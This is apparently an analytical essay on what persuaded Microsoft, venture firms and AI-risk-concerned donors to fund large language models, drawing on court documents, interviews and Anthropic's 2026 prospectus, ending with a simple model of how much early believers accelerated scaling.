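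It is harder to argue that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was copying others. He ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade. According to an interview he gave the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in May 2023, the fund had about 1,000 graphics chips in 2019 and later built a cluster of roughly 10,000. Liang said that GPT-3 had made the direction clear in 2020 and that pursuing it would take a great deal of compute. He recalled that when High-Flyer invested in its second cluster in 2021, most people still couldn't understand why.

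Liang said the main reason was curiosity about what AI could do. He suspected that human thought might essentially be a process of language, in which case something like human intelligence could emerge from a large language model. This is similar to Sutskever's argument about predicting text. Liang also said plainly that his new lab's goal was AGI. In a second interview, in July 2024, he said AGI might take two, five or ten years but would happen within his lifetime.

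Liang had no evident ties to people worried about AI risk. If his account is right, he read about GPT-3, concluded that scale was the way forward, and spent a large amount of his firm's money on that basis more than a year before ChatGPT. Of the people who controlled large budgets at these labs, he best fits the idea of someone persuaded by evidence alone.

But Liang's account dates from 2023, when having seen all this coming reflected well on him. A hedge fund can also use 10,000 chips to look for patterns in stock prices, and High-Flyer didn't announce a lab devoted to AGI until April 2023, five months after ChatGPT. The 2021 purchase shows that Liang was willing to bet on compute early, but not how much of that bet was on AGI.

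## Why Microsoft funded OpenAI

Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI on July 22, 2019. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws six months later, and GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Microsoft therefore made its first large investment before the publication of the two results that people now cite most often as evidence for scaling. OpenAI may have shown Microsoft early scaling curves in private, but none appear in the best-known emails and memos about the deal.

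Two lawsuits have made Microsoft's decision the best documented of any investor in OpenAI. The US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google revealed an email exchange from June 2019, which Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, describes as heavily redacted. Most of the other documents come from Musk v. Altman, Musk's suit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of them and warns that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Redactions also hid important details, such as what a deal with OpenAI would have cost Microsoft. In January 2026 that figure was missing from the public version of a 2017 email, and it emerged only in May.

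Both sides in Musk's lawsuit had reasons to emphasize money. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft had helped turn a charity into a business. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the funding had been commercial from the beginning, not charity, according to Quartz (2026). If anyone at Microsoft wrote in 2019 that AGI was near, neither side had much to gain from showing it to the jury. Jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they never decided on Microsoft's role.

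### Microsoft turns OpenAI down

Microsoft first wanted OpenAI as a customer. When the lab launched in December 2015, it listed Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as a donor. Within hours, Nadella asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?" Microsoft was trying to catch up with AWS through its own cloud service, Azure, and in 2016 it won OpenAI over by offering $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. In an internal slide deck, Microsoft predicted a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics chips. Microsoft also asked OpenAI to "evangelize" Azure, a demand that Musk said made him feel nauseous, GeekWire reports. Microsoft dropped the demand after OpenAI objected.

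OpenAI soon wanted much more computing. In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers so that OpenAI could train programs to play Dota 2. In August, after OpenAI's program had beaten the best players one-on-one, Altman proposed a partnership on the five-on-five game. He thought the project would need about $300 million of computing at list prices, most of which OpenAI couldn't pay for, and would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI".

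PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes the internal discussion. Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million over three years on the 2016 deal, but OpenAI was using up its allowance in half that time. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, was willing to treat a reasonable loss as a marketing expense, but he calculated that the new deal would cost about $150 million, which made it "a non-starter". Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in return for more support. Xbox was interested, but not enough to cover the extra $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

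In January 2018 Nadella told his executives that Musk was saying OpenAI was close to big breakthroughs in AGI. Nadella couldn't tell what research the lab was doing or how it would help Microsoft, though he thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and wrote in an email that he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI" (Sherwood News, *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work*, 2026).

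That same month, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. Scott and Shum were writing about immediate breakthroughs, so they did not rule this out, but neither treated it as a reason to fund OpenAI.

The Microsoft executives' main argument for paying was that OpenAI might otherwise go to Amazon. Scott worried that it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure. In Zander's worst case, OpenAI would then produce "some big new innovation" and share it with a competitor. These fears weren't enough to persuade Microsoft to pay. Brett Tanzer, one of the executives dealing with OpenAI, had already told Altman that he was having trouble finding anyone at Microsoft to sponsor a bigger deal.

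Concern about AI risk, if anything, counted against OpenAI. Eric Horvitz, one of Microsoft's most senior scientists, suspected that the Dota work was "motivated by a need to show how AI can crush humans", because Musk wanted people to worry about AI. Microsoft's publicity staff already believed that Nadella didn't want to promote machines beating humans. Microsoft had heard about AGI directly from Musk, one of the most prominent people warning of its dangers, and its executives either doubted him or disliked the message.

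### Six months to copy BERT

By the summer of 2019, OpenAI had a better offer and Google had made Microsoft nervous.

Over dinner in late 2018, Altman told Scott that OpenAI was raising $500 million through a new company whose investors could earn a large but limited return. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who sat on Microsoft's board, was investing. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a 2022 message in which Altman called Hoffman "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done". OpenAI had until then been only an unprofitable customer for Microsoft, which could now negotiate for a share of the profits and rights to the technology.

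Scott explained the worry about Google in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, on June 12, 2019 (*Thoughts on OpenAI*, Nadella and Scott, 2019). He admitted that he had been wrong to be dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over "game-playing" stunts. He began to take them seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

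His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft had the design to work from but took about six months to train the model because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Scott reported that one measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points because of such models, and that Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good". He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, the same day and wrote that it explained "why I want us to do this".

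The email is good evidence that results changed Scott's mind, since he wrote it at the time and was admitting an error. But the results he described were in products, and better search answers are a reason to want large language models whether or not they lead to AGI. He doesn't mention AGI in the public parts of the email, but most of its four pages are blacked out, so he may have discussed it there.

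Scott and Hood made a similar case that month when they asked Microsoft's board for the $1 billion. According to GeekWire's report on Scott's testimony, they wrote in their memo that Google had pulled ahead, that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results, and that building a program without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". Scott also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what infrastructure it needed to build.

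Gates received the same email and was not persuaded to back OpenAI. Nadella testified that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". In an October 2025 interview, reported by Fortune (2025), Nadella recalled Gates warning him that he would "burn this billion dollars". Nadella also said it had not been hard to convince anyone that AI was an important area. That may be true of 2019, but it doesn't fit early 2018, when Tanzer couldn't find a sponsor.

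In a 2025 deposition, Nadella said that he and Scott drove the decision because they had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives. By then, the choice looked very good. Scott's email partly supports this account, because language models had made him take the labs seriously. Microsoft also had a recent OpenAI model to judge, since GPT-2 had been announced in February 2019. However, the visible examples in the email all come from Google.

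### What Microsoft had to believe in 2019

Microsoft could accept the terms without a strong belief in AGI. The agreement capped the return on its $1 billion investment at 20 times that amount, or $20 billion. If the investment paid either $20 billion or nothing, Microsoft would break even on average with a 5% chance of success. Hood wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more by selling it computing on Azure. Microsoft could also afford the investment, since by Andy Jones's estimate it was spending about $40 billion a year on research, equipment and buildings.

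Musk's lawyers say the board initially approved $2 billion, but Microsoft then invested only half of it to "press OpenAI to commercialize". GeekWire describes an option to invest a second billion, which may be the same arrangement, but doesn't mention this motive. If the lawyers are right, Microsoft invested less so that OpenAI would turn its research into products sooner.

When the companies announced the deal, Altman said AGI would be the most important technological development in human history, and Nadella spoke of wanting to "democratize AI". The terms Fortune (2019) reported were more practical. OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, the companies would develop supercomputers together, and Microsoft would be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology.

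Rivalry with Google is the best-supported motive, because Scott stressed it in both his email and the memo to the board. Azure revenue made the price easier to accept. Promises about AGI can't explain why Microsoft changed its mind, since Musk and Altman had been promising breakthroughs since 2017 and Microsoft had turned them down. The effect of Google's progress is harder to separate from that of OpenAI's better terms. In January 2018 Nadella had complained that Microsoft was only renting out hardware and learning nothing from it. A license and a joint supercomputer addressed that complaint, and he might have accepted them even if Google had never built BERT.

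### GPT-3 and a second round

Within six months of the deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Microsoft therefore helped pay for the model that later impressed people such as Liang Wenfeng, partly because it was worried about Google.

Microsoft took an exclusive license to GPT-3 in September 2020. The following February, while the companies were negotiating a new investment, Altman wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". They closed the deal in March 2021 for up to $2 billion and didn't disclose it until January 2023. According to the filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, the deal let Microsoft place up to ten employees at OpenAI and sell products based on any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, whereas the 2019 license had covered only one. In June 2021, Microsoft released GitHub Copilot,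 a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type.

This round is a fair test of how GPT-3 affected Microsoft's views, because Microsoft had better access to the model than any other outside company. It evidently valued the technology more than before, since it accepted a lower cap on returns, six times its investment, and wanted rights to many more models. But the amount was modest for a company its size. If Microsoft already had an option to invest a second billion dollars, GPT-3 may have persuaded it to add only one billion more. An investor who thought AGI was a few years away would probably have offered more, unless OpenAI had no use for the money yet.

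The rights Microsoft bought in 2021 also excluded AGI. For years, Microsoft stood to lose access to future models under its agreements if OpenAI's board declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft would have given up little by accepting this clause if it thought AGI was distant, though OpenAI might also have refused to sell on any other terms. In October 2025 the companies gave the decision to an independent panel, and in 2026 they removed the clause. Microsoft evidently came to see the clause as a real risk, whether because AGI seemed closer or because OpenAI's board could make the declaration early.

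### IBM and the next $10 billion

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella emailed colleagues that Microsoft must not end up in IBM's old position, with OpenAI in Microsoft's old role. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* explains that IBM built a personal computer in the 1980s but left the operating system to Microsoft, then a small company, which went on to dominate the industry.

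Nadella told the court that the investment was a "one-way door". Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce chips from its own AI teams. GeekWire quotes him as saying that Microsoft was also "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", because OpenAI would develop much of the core technology.

The April email implies a much higher opinion of OpenAI than anything Microsoft's executives wrote in 2018. ChatGPT was still seven months away and OpenAI hadn't finished training GPT-4, so Nadella must have based his view on GPT-3, Copilot and whatever OpenAI had shown him privately. He evidently thought language models might become as important to the industry as the operating system had been. That forecast was bold, but it was about who would control a valuable product and didn't depend on AGI.

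Microsoft also wanted proof that customers would pay. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that, according to Nadella and Scott, OpenAI needed to reach that figure to justify the next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. The target was only 1% of the possible investment, so its purpose must have been to show demand. OpenAI responded by expanding its efforts to sell to businesses.

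The executives were also watching the technology. On August 24, 2022, Gates hosted a dinner at his home where Altman demonstrated GPT-4 to Nadella, Scott and several researchers. This account comes from a draft chapter of a book Nadella was co-writing in 2023, which says Gates had long wanted a capable AI assistant but had doubted that language models were the way to build one. The draft calls the system a forthcoming version of ChatGPT, which first came out three months after the dinner, so the account was written with some hindsight.

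The companies had begun negotiating that summer, so ChatGPT's success can't have started the talks, but it did make the investment easier to defend. By early 2023 OpenAI had six million daily users, the most its computers could handle, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Nadella texted Altman to ask when paid subscriptions would begin and, two weeks later, how many subscribers there were. Microsoft announced the new investment that January.

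In a memo to the board that month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes this as a goal. The figure equals the sum of the caps that Musk's lawyers list for the three rounds:

| Round | Invested | Cap on the return | Maximum return | Chance of the maximum needed to break even |
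|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion | 5% |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion | 17% |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times at first | $60 billion | 17% |
| All three | $13 billion | | $92 billion | 14% |

The last column assumes that each investment pays its maximum or nothing, and ignores Azure revenue. The $92 billion was the most the contracts allowed before the cap began rising by 20% a year in 2025, so it is a poor guide to what Microsoft expected to earn. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. But Microsoft risked ten times as much in 2023 as in 2019, on terms that required better odds, so it must have become much more confident that OpenAI would succeed commercially. The 2023 agreement still excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights.

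The $13 billion turned out to be the smaller part of Microsoft's spending on OpenAI. A Microsoft executive testified in May 2026 that the total, including data centers and hosting, would pass $100 billion by the end of June. OpenAI had already promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, which fits Hood's view in 2019 that the cloud would bring in most of the money.

### What Microsoft might have built alone

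The people who designed OpenAI's pitch already believed in scaling. They had concluded in 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of compute, and OpenAI's later for-profit company gave them a way to raise the money. Fear of AI had also shaped the lab from the start. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed to Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" for the new lab. Microsoft's executives showed little interest in these beliefs, but OpenAI might not have existed if its founders hadn't held them. Scott also credited the game-playing projects with producing the infrastructure behind the new language models, and Microsoft had refused to pay for one of those projects in 2017.

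Without OpenAI, Microsoft would probably have done what Gates wanted. Its worry about Google was reason enough to spend more on language models, and its own teams narrowed the gap quickly. Turing-NLG, which Microsoft announced eight months after Scott's email, had 50 times as many parameters as the model the company had taken six months to copy. GPT-3 was another ten times larger, and nothing in the released emails suggests that Microsoft planned to build anything that size by itself.

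OpenAI would have struggled to build GPT-3 at its own expense. Nadella testified that other potential investors had declined to fund the lab before Microsoft invested. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the money in the for-profit company at the time of the 2019 deal, so all other investors together had contributed less than $200 million.

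## What persuaded venture investors

A few private investors put money into OpenAI's for-profit company before Microsoft did. When OpenAI (2019) announced the company that March, it named two of them, Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures. Khosla is a venture capital firm, which invests other people's money in young companies, expects many to fail, and relies on a few very large successes.

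### Khosla's apology letter

Vinod Khosla's venture firm invested $50 million in OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion. According to Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, this was twice as large as any initial investment Khosla had made in 40 years, and the only one for which his firm had apologized to its investors. He told them he knew how "foolhardy" the deal looked. Venture firms normally check a start-up's accounts, contracts and ownership before investing, but Khosla said OpenAI's unusual governance made it "almost impossible to diligence" (Fortune, 2023).

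Khosla recalls that Google and Baidu were racing ahead, that he didn't want Chinese AI to dominate the West, and that he wanted many people to benefit from AI. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a month before it named him as an investor, but he doesn't cite GPT-2 or a scaling curve as a reason for investing. He gave this account in 2026, when his stake was worth billions. The letter is better evidence of what he thought in 2019, though it is known mainly from his description.

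Vinod Khosla had no evident ties to risk-concerned circles, and he had been arguing since 2012 that algorithms would take over most of what doctors do. He also didn't need to think AGI was likely in order to invest. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, so he could make up to $5 billion on his $50 million, and a 1% chance of that return was enough to break even on average. Hoffman's money came from a charity, so it is even weaker evidence that he thought AGI was likely.

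### Anthropic before ChatGPT

Anthropic is a better test, because its founders had done much of the research on scaling and could explain it to investors in person. Anj Midha, an investor who introduced them to venture firms, said on the podcast 20VC (2026) that 21 of the 22 turned them down. According to a summary of the interview, Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, most of the firms asked what GPT-3 was. The founders had hoped to raise $500 million but had to lower their target to $100 million.

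GPT-3 had been public for most of a year by then. Most of these firms had apparently never looked at the evidence for scaling, so their refusals don't show that it was weak. But they could have heard about it from the people who produced it, and they still declined.

Midha was one of the few who said yes, so the story makes him look good. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, similarly recalls in *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) that AI was "not viewed as this supersexy, exciting thing". Anthropic also had no product or revenue, which would have put off many firms whatever they thought of scaling.

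Rich individuals supplied the money instead, and the most important of them were worried about AI. In May 2021 Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million round. *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (Chen, 2026) reports that he was joined by Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also took part, although he didn't belong to those circles.

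Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, which Anthropic announced in April 2022 (Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*). He contributed $500 million of it. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was effective altruism's most famous donor until the exchange collapsed and he went to prison for fraud. Dario Amodei said at the time that Anthropic would explore the "predictable scaling properties of machine learning systems" and the unpredictable ways in which abilities and dangers emerge, so scaling was openly part of what Bankman-Fried was funding.

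These investors also had motives that an ordinary venture firm wouldn't share. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he had invested in AI companies partly to push them toward safety, and that he thought this strategy had failed. Someone with that aim might invest even if he expected to lose the money.

Mainstream venture firms invested in some language-model start-ups before ChatGPT. Cohere, a Canadian company co-founded by one of the transformer's inventors, raised $40 million in a round led by Index Ventures in 2021 and $125 million in one led by Tiger Global in early 2022. Greylock and another firm led a $65 million investment in Adept, which David Luan had co-founded after leaving Google. The three rounds totaled $230 million, about a third of what Anthropic raised in the same period. Cohere and Adept were also easier to understand as businesses, since Cohere sold language models to companies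 and Adept was building software that could operate other software.

### The first money after ChatGPT

Singh reports that Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 and that Amodei held it back, partly because he feared it would start a race. In November FTX collapsed, and 19 days later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic had lost its largest backer, but it no longer needed to raise money from people who worried about AI.

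In early 2023 Spark Capital, a mainstream venture firm, agreed to lead a $300 million funding round that valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion before the new money. Clark reports in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* that Google had already invested $400 million. Anthropic still had very little revenue, and Clark attributes the valuation to a "recent fervor" for generative AI. By May the round had grown to $450 million.

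Anthropic's valuation had hardly changed. Chen writes that Bankman-Fried at one time held about 13.56% of the company. If he bought that share for his $500 million, he valued Anthropic at about $3.7 billion, only a tenth less than Spark did. ChatGPT at first had much more effect on who was willing to invest than on the price they would pay.

Stanford University's AI Index found that private investment in generative AI, which includes language models, grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. Investors were moving money out of other kinds of AI and into generative AI. But a few very large deals by Microsoft, Amazon and Google made up much of the $25.2 billion, so fewer investors had changed their minds than the total suggests.

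### The 2023 pitch

TechCrunch obtained the slides Anthropic was showing investors that spring. The company planned a model called Claude-Next, ten times as capable as the best AI of the day, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Training would take about 10²⁵ operations on tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic told investors that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

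The slides in effect combined the three claims behind the case for near-term AGI: that more compute makes a better model, that a better model can do a large share of human work, and that this will happen soon. The slides' further claim that the winner would stay ahead gave investors a reason to invest immediately. An investor could accept all this without using the term AGI, because automating much of the economy is a very large market.

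The planned training run would use about four times as much compute as Google had used for PaLM a year earlier and, by Epoch AI's estimate, half as much as OpenAI had already used for GPT-4. TechCrunch was therefore wrong to describe it as several orders of magnitude larger than any model of the time. The prediction about a permanent lead hasn't come true either. Khosla told Lazarus in 2026 that the best model would probably come from a different company every six months.

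### Who paid, and how much

| Date | Lead or main investor | Amount | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $124 million | Not published |
| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried | $580 million | About $3.7 billion, judging by his stake |
| Spring 2023 | Spark Capital | $450 million | $4.1 billion before the new money |
| Early 2024 | Menlo Ventures | Over $500 million | $18 billion |
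| March 2025 | Lightspeed Venture Partners | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| November 2026 | Buyers of its first public shares | $119.5 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The table leaves out several rounds and the cloud companies' investments. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and became its main supplier of computing, much as Microsoft had done with OpenAI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's total fundraising before it sold shares to the public at $141 billion. The two rounds before ChatGPT raised $704 million, 0.5% of that total.

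That small share paid for the company's first two years, when almost nobody else would invest. If Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had refused, Anthropic might not have had a model to show Spark in 2023.

### Reasons in investors' own words

Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures explained his decision to invest in Anthropic in an October 2026 podcast interview, which Huxiu's *Anthropic 早期投资人深度访谈* (2026) presents in Chinese. He first invested in 2023, when by his account Anthropic had no product and no revenue. The deal broke the rules of every fund his firm managed, but he thought a real change in technology justified an exception. To lead the next investment, he had to raise a special fund of more than $500 million, partly from investors such as state pension funds, without showing them any of Anthropic's financial forecasts. For more than a month he feared that the fundraising would fail.

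Murphy emphasizes the quality of Anthropic's technology and Dario Amodei's ability to recruit researchers, who often want to work for someone like themselves. He also says that businesses can use AI immediately and already know what they would pay for, whereas during the internet bubble of 1999 too few people had fast connections or could pay online. These arguments are about a company and its customers. Murphy's firm held about $25 billion of Anthropic shares at the offering price, so he has an interest in making the decision to invest sound sensible.

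Some evidence from before the outcome was known supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bessemer Venture Partners warned in an April 2024 memo that it could lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets. This is an ordinary commercial risk. In March 2025 Notable Capital put about a tenth of the American part of its fund into Anthropic. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision baffled the firm's backers. The price was the highest the firm had paid in 25 years, Anthropic trailed OpenAI, and DeepSeek had just released a strong competing model.

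Sequoia Capital had connected scale with profit before ChatGPT. *Generative AI: A Creative New World*, a September 2022 essay by its partners Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, pointed out that the compute used to train models had grown by six orders of magnitude between 2015 and 2020, and that models had overtaken people on several tests over that period. Huang and Grady predicted trillions of dollars of economic value. Their essay is mostly about tools for writing, coding and design, so it is a good example of investors accepting the evidence for scale and drawing a conclusion about products.

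By January 2026 Grady and Huang had adopted the term AGI in their essay *2026: This is AGI*. They defined it as "the ability to figure things out" and thought coding agents already had it. That is a much lower bar than doing most intellectual work about as well as people can. An investor who announces a belief in AGI may therefore mean products that are already on sale.

Midha starts with Sutton's bitter lesson, which, according to the Podcast Digest summary, he thinks still holds in fields that AI has barely explored, such as the search for new superconductors, where more compute keeps bringing larger gains. On 20VC he called the rumor that scaling laws are dead dangerously wrong, and he lists compute first among the bottlenecks that hold AI back. His argument runs from Sutton's essay through the scaling laws to a reason to buy more chips. But Midha helped start Periodic Labs, which uses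 compute in just this way, and he was speaking years after his investment in Anthropic had succeeded, so his account is better evidence of how investors now explain the spending than of what first convinced them.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner took the scaling argument directly to investors. He had worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable fund and then on safety at OpenAI. In 2024 he started an investment firm named after his essay *Situational Awareness*. His first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. He hired Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI risk, as director of research.

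The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year. Some of its investors had agreed not to withdraw their money for years. It held shares in companies that make chips, supply electricity or build data centers, as well as a stake in Anthropic.

This is the clearest case of an argument from people concerned about AI risk leading investors to commit money, but it came late, and the backers were already familiar with the subject. Friedman had run GitHub when it introduced Copilot, so he had seen a language model become a product three years earlier. The firm's investments also don't depend on AGI, since a power company earns more whenever somebody builds a data center next to it. Investors who doubted Aschenbrenner's date for AGI could still have thought him unusually well informed about what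 the labs would buy.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public for the first time. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The seven founders together control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board.

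The people who worried about AI provided Anthropic's first money, but they are not its largest owners. The prospectus projected that Amazon would own 14.7% after the IPO and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Both companies sell computing power to Anthropic. The founders together own about 13%, based on the share values in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). No venture firm owns more than 5%.

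In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders call AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" (TechSpot, *Anthropic files to go public*, 2026). They also warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who often writes about such risks, thinks the prospectus plays them down to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. In his reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

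So the founders are still betting on something like AGI, and they tell investors so. But they also published financial accounts that a buyer could judge without an opinion on that bet. By the time investors were buying shares, the founders were losing old allies. Nolan reports that some prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day the shares began trading.

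### Spending that demand can justify

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all of the company's compute commitments at about $800 billion. Taken alone, commitments this large look like the behavior of people who expect AGI.

Anthropic's sales make venture investors' bets on it look less strange. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as much as a year earlier. Dina reports that in the third quarter Anthropic took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing, up from 68 cents a year before. Anthropic did report a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge.

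If the $800 billion of commitments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would spend $80 billion a year on computing. At $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing, that would imply sales of about $138 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualized, so sales would have to roughly double. That target is demanding, and it would be harder to meet if the contracts were shorter or customers began to pay less. But a company whose sales have just grown 14-fold can aim for it without assuming that its models will match people at most intellectual work.

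The share price can be explained in the same way:

| | March 2025 | November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Anthropic | $61.5 billion | $1.5 trillion | 24 times |
| Revenue at a yearly rate | $2.3 billion | $67 billion | 29 times |
| Value divided by revenue | 27 | 22 | |

The revenue figures come from the first half of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Investors paid slightly less for each dollar of sales in 2026 than in 2025, so the price does not imply that they had become more confident about AGI. They must still have expected a lot of growth, since 22 times revenue is a very high price for a company of this size.

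One weakness in this argument is that AI companies and their suppliers pay each other. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering price. They all sell chips or computing to the industry, and some of that money will return to them as orders. Chip orders are therefore a poor measure of what AI is worth to its users. Anthropic's revenue is a better measure, although some of its customers are start-ups that pay with venture capital. An investor who thinks the models will never be more than good tools can defend the spending as long as Anthropic's customers keep paying.

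## How much later scaling would have come without its early believers

By 2026 an investor could justify buying Anthropic's shares on its sales alone, but in 2020 large language models had almost no customers. People who already believed in scaling funded the models in the years between. How much they mattered depends on how long other companies would have taken to build models that people would pay for.

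### The argument of August 2020

Three months after OpenAI published GPT-3, Gwern Branwen and a LessWrong commenter argued about how much scaling depended on OpenAI. The commenter doubted that progress toward larger models would slow for long if OpenAI changed direction. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters "as practically an afterthought", and Microsoft seemed to have built its 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG mostly to test some training software. The commenter expected such companies to keep enlarging their models one paper at a time to stay competitive, and thought OpenAI's belief in scale had let it skip these steps and gain "at best a handful of years".

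GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train. The commenter's best point was that a large company could hope to earn that back from ordinary products, so it didn't need to decide whether the eventual payoff would be a hundred million dollars or a hundred trillion.

Branwen replied that countless companies could have gained an edge this way for years, or even decades, and hadn't. Branwen explained this with a rough formula in which resources multiplied by fanaticism stay below a small constant. People with a lot of money rarely have much conviction, so an idea has to wait until it is cheap enough for a fanatic to try. The cost of compute had to fall to about $1,000 before anyone bothered to train AlexNet. Branwen also thought that a few years was a long time if AGI might be only a decade away, and long enough to decide who built it first. The commenter answered that it's hard to be fanatical without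 results, and that by 2020 AI had plenty of them.

Other labs built models of GPT-3's size within about two years, but they were copying GPT-3, so their pace doesn't show what they would have done without it. The trend just before GPT-3 is a better guide. Nvidia announced its model in August 2019, and Microsoft announced one twice as large six months later. At that pace, someone would have reached 175 billion parameters around October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. This favors the commenter, though the trend is based on only two models. Nvidia had also copied GPT-2's design, so OpenAI had influenced even these models.

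### How the delay depends on growth

A simple model shows what the two sides were really disagreeing about. Suppose the compute in the largest training run normally grows by a factor of *g* every year, and one lab suddenly jumps ahead by a factor of *J*. Without the jump, the field would need *d* years to reach the same level, where *g*^*d* = *J*. Taking logarithms gives:

*d* = ln *J* / ln *g*

GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG, the largest dense model before it, so ten is a reasonable value for *J*. The growth rate is harder to choose because Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) gives several, which differ by period and type of model.

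The table is based on the assumptions that GPT-4 used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, that the largest run in May 2020 was a tenth the size of GPT-3's, and that compute then grew steadily.

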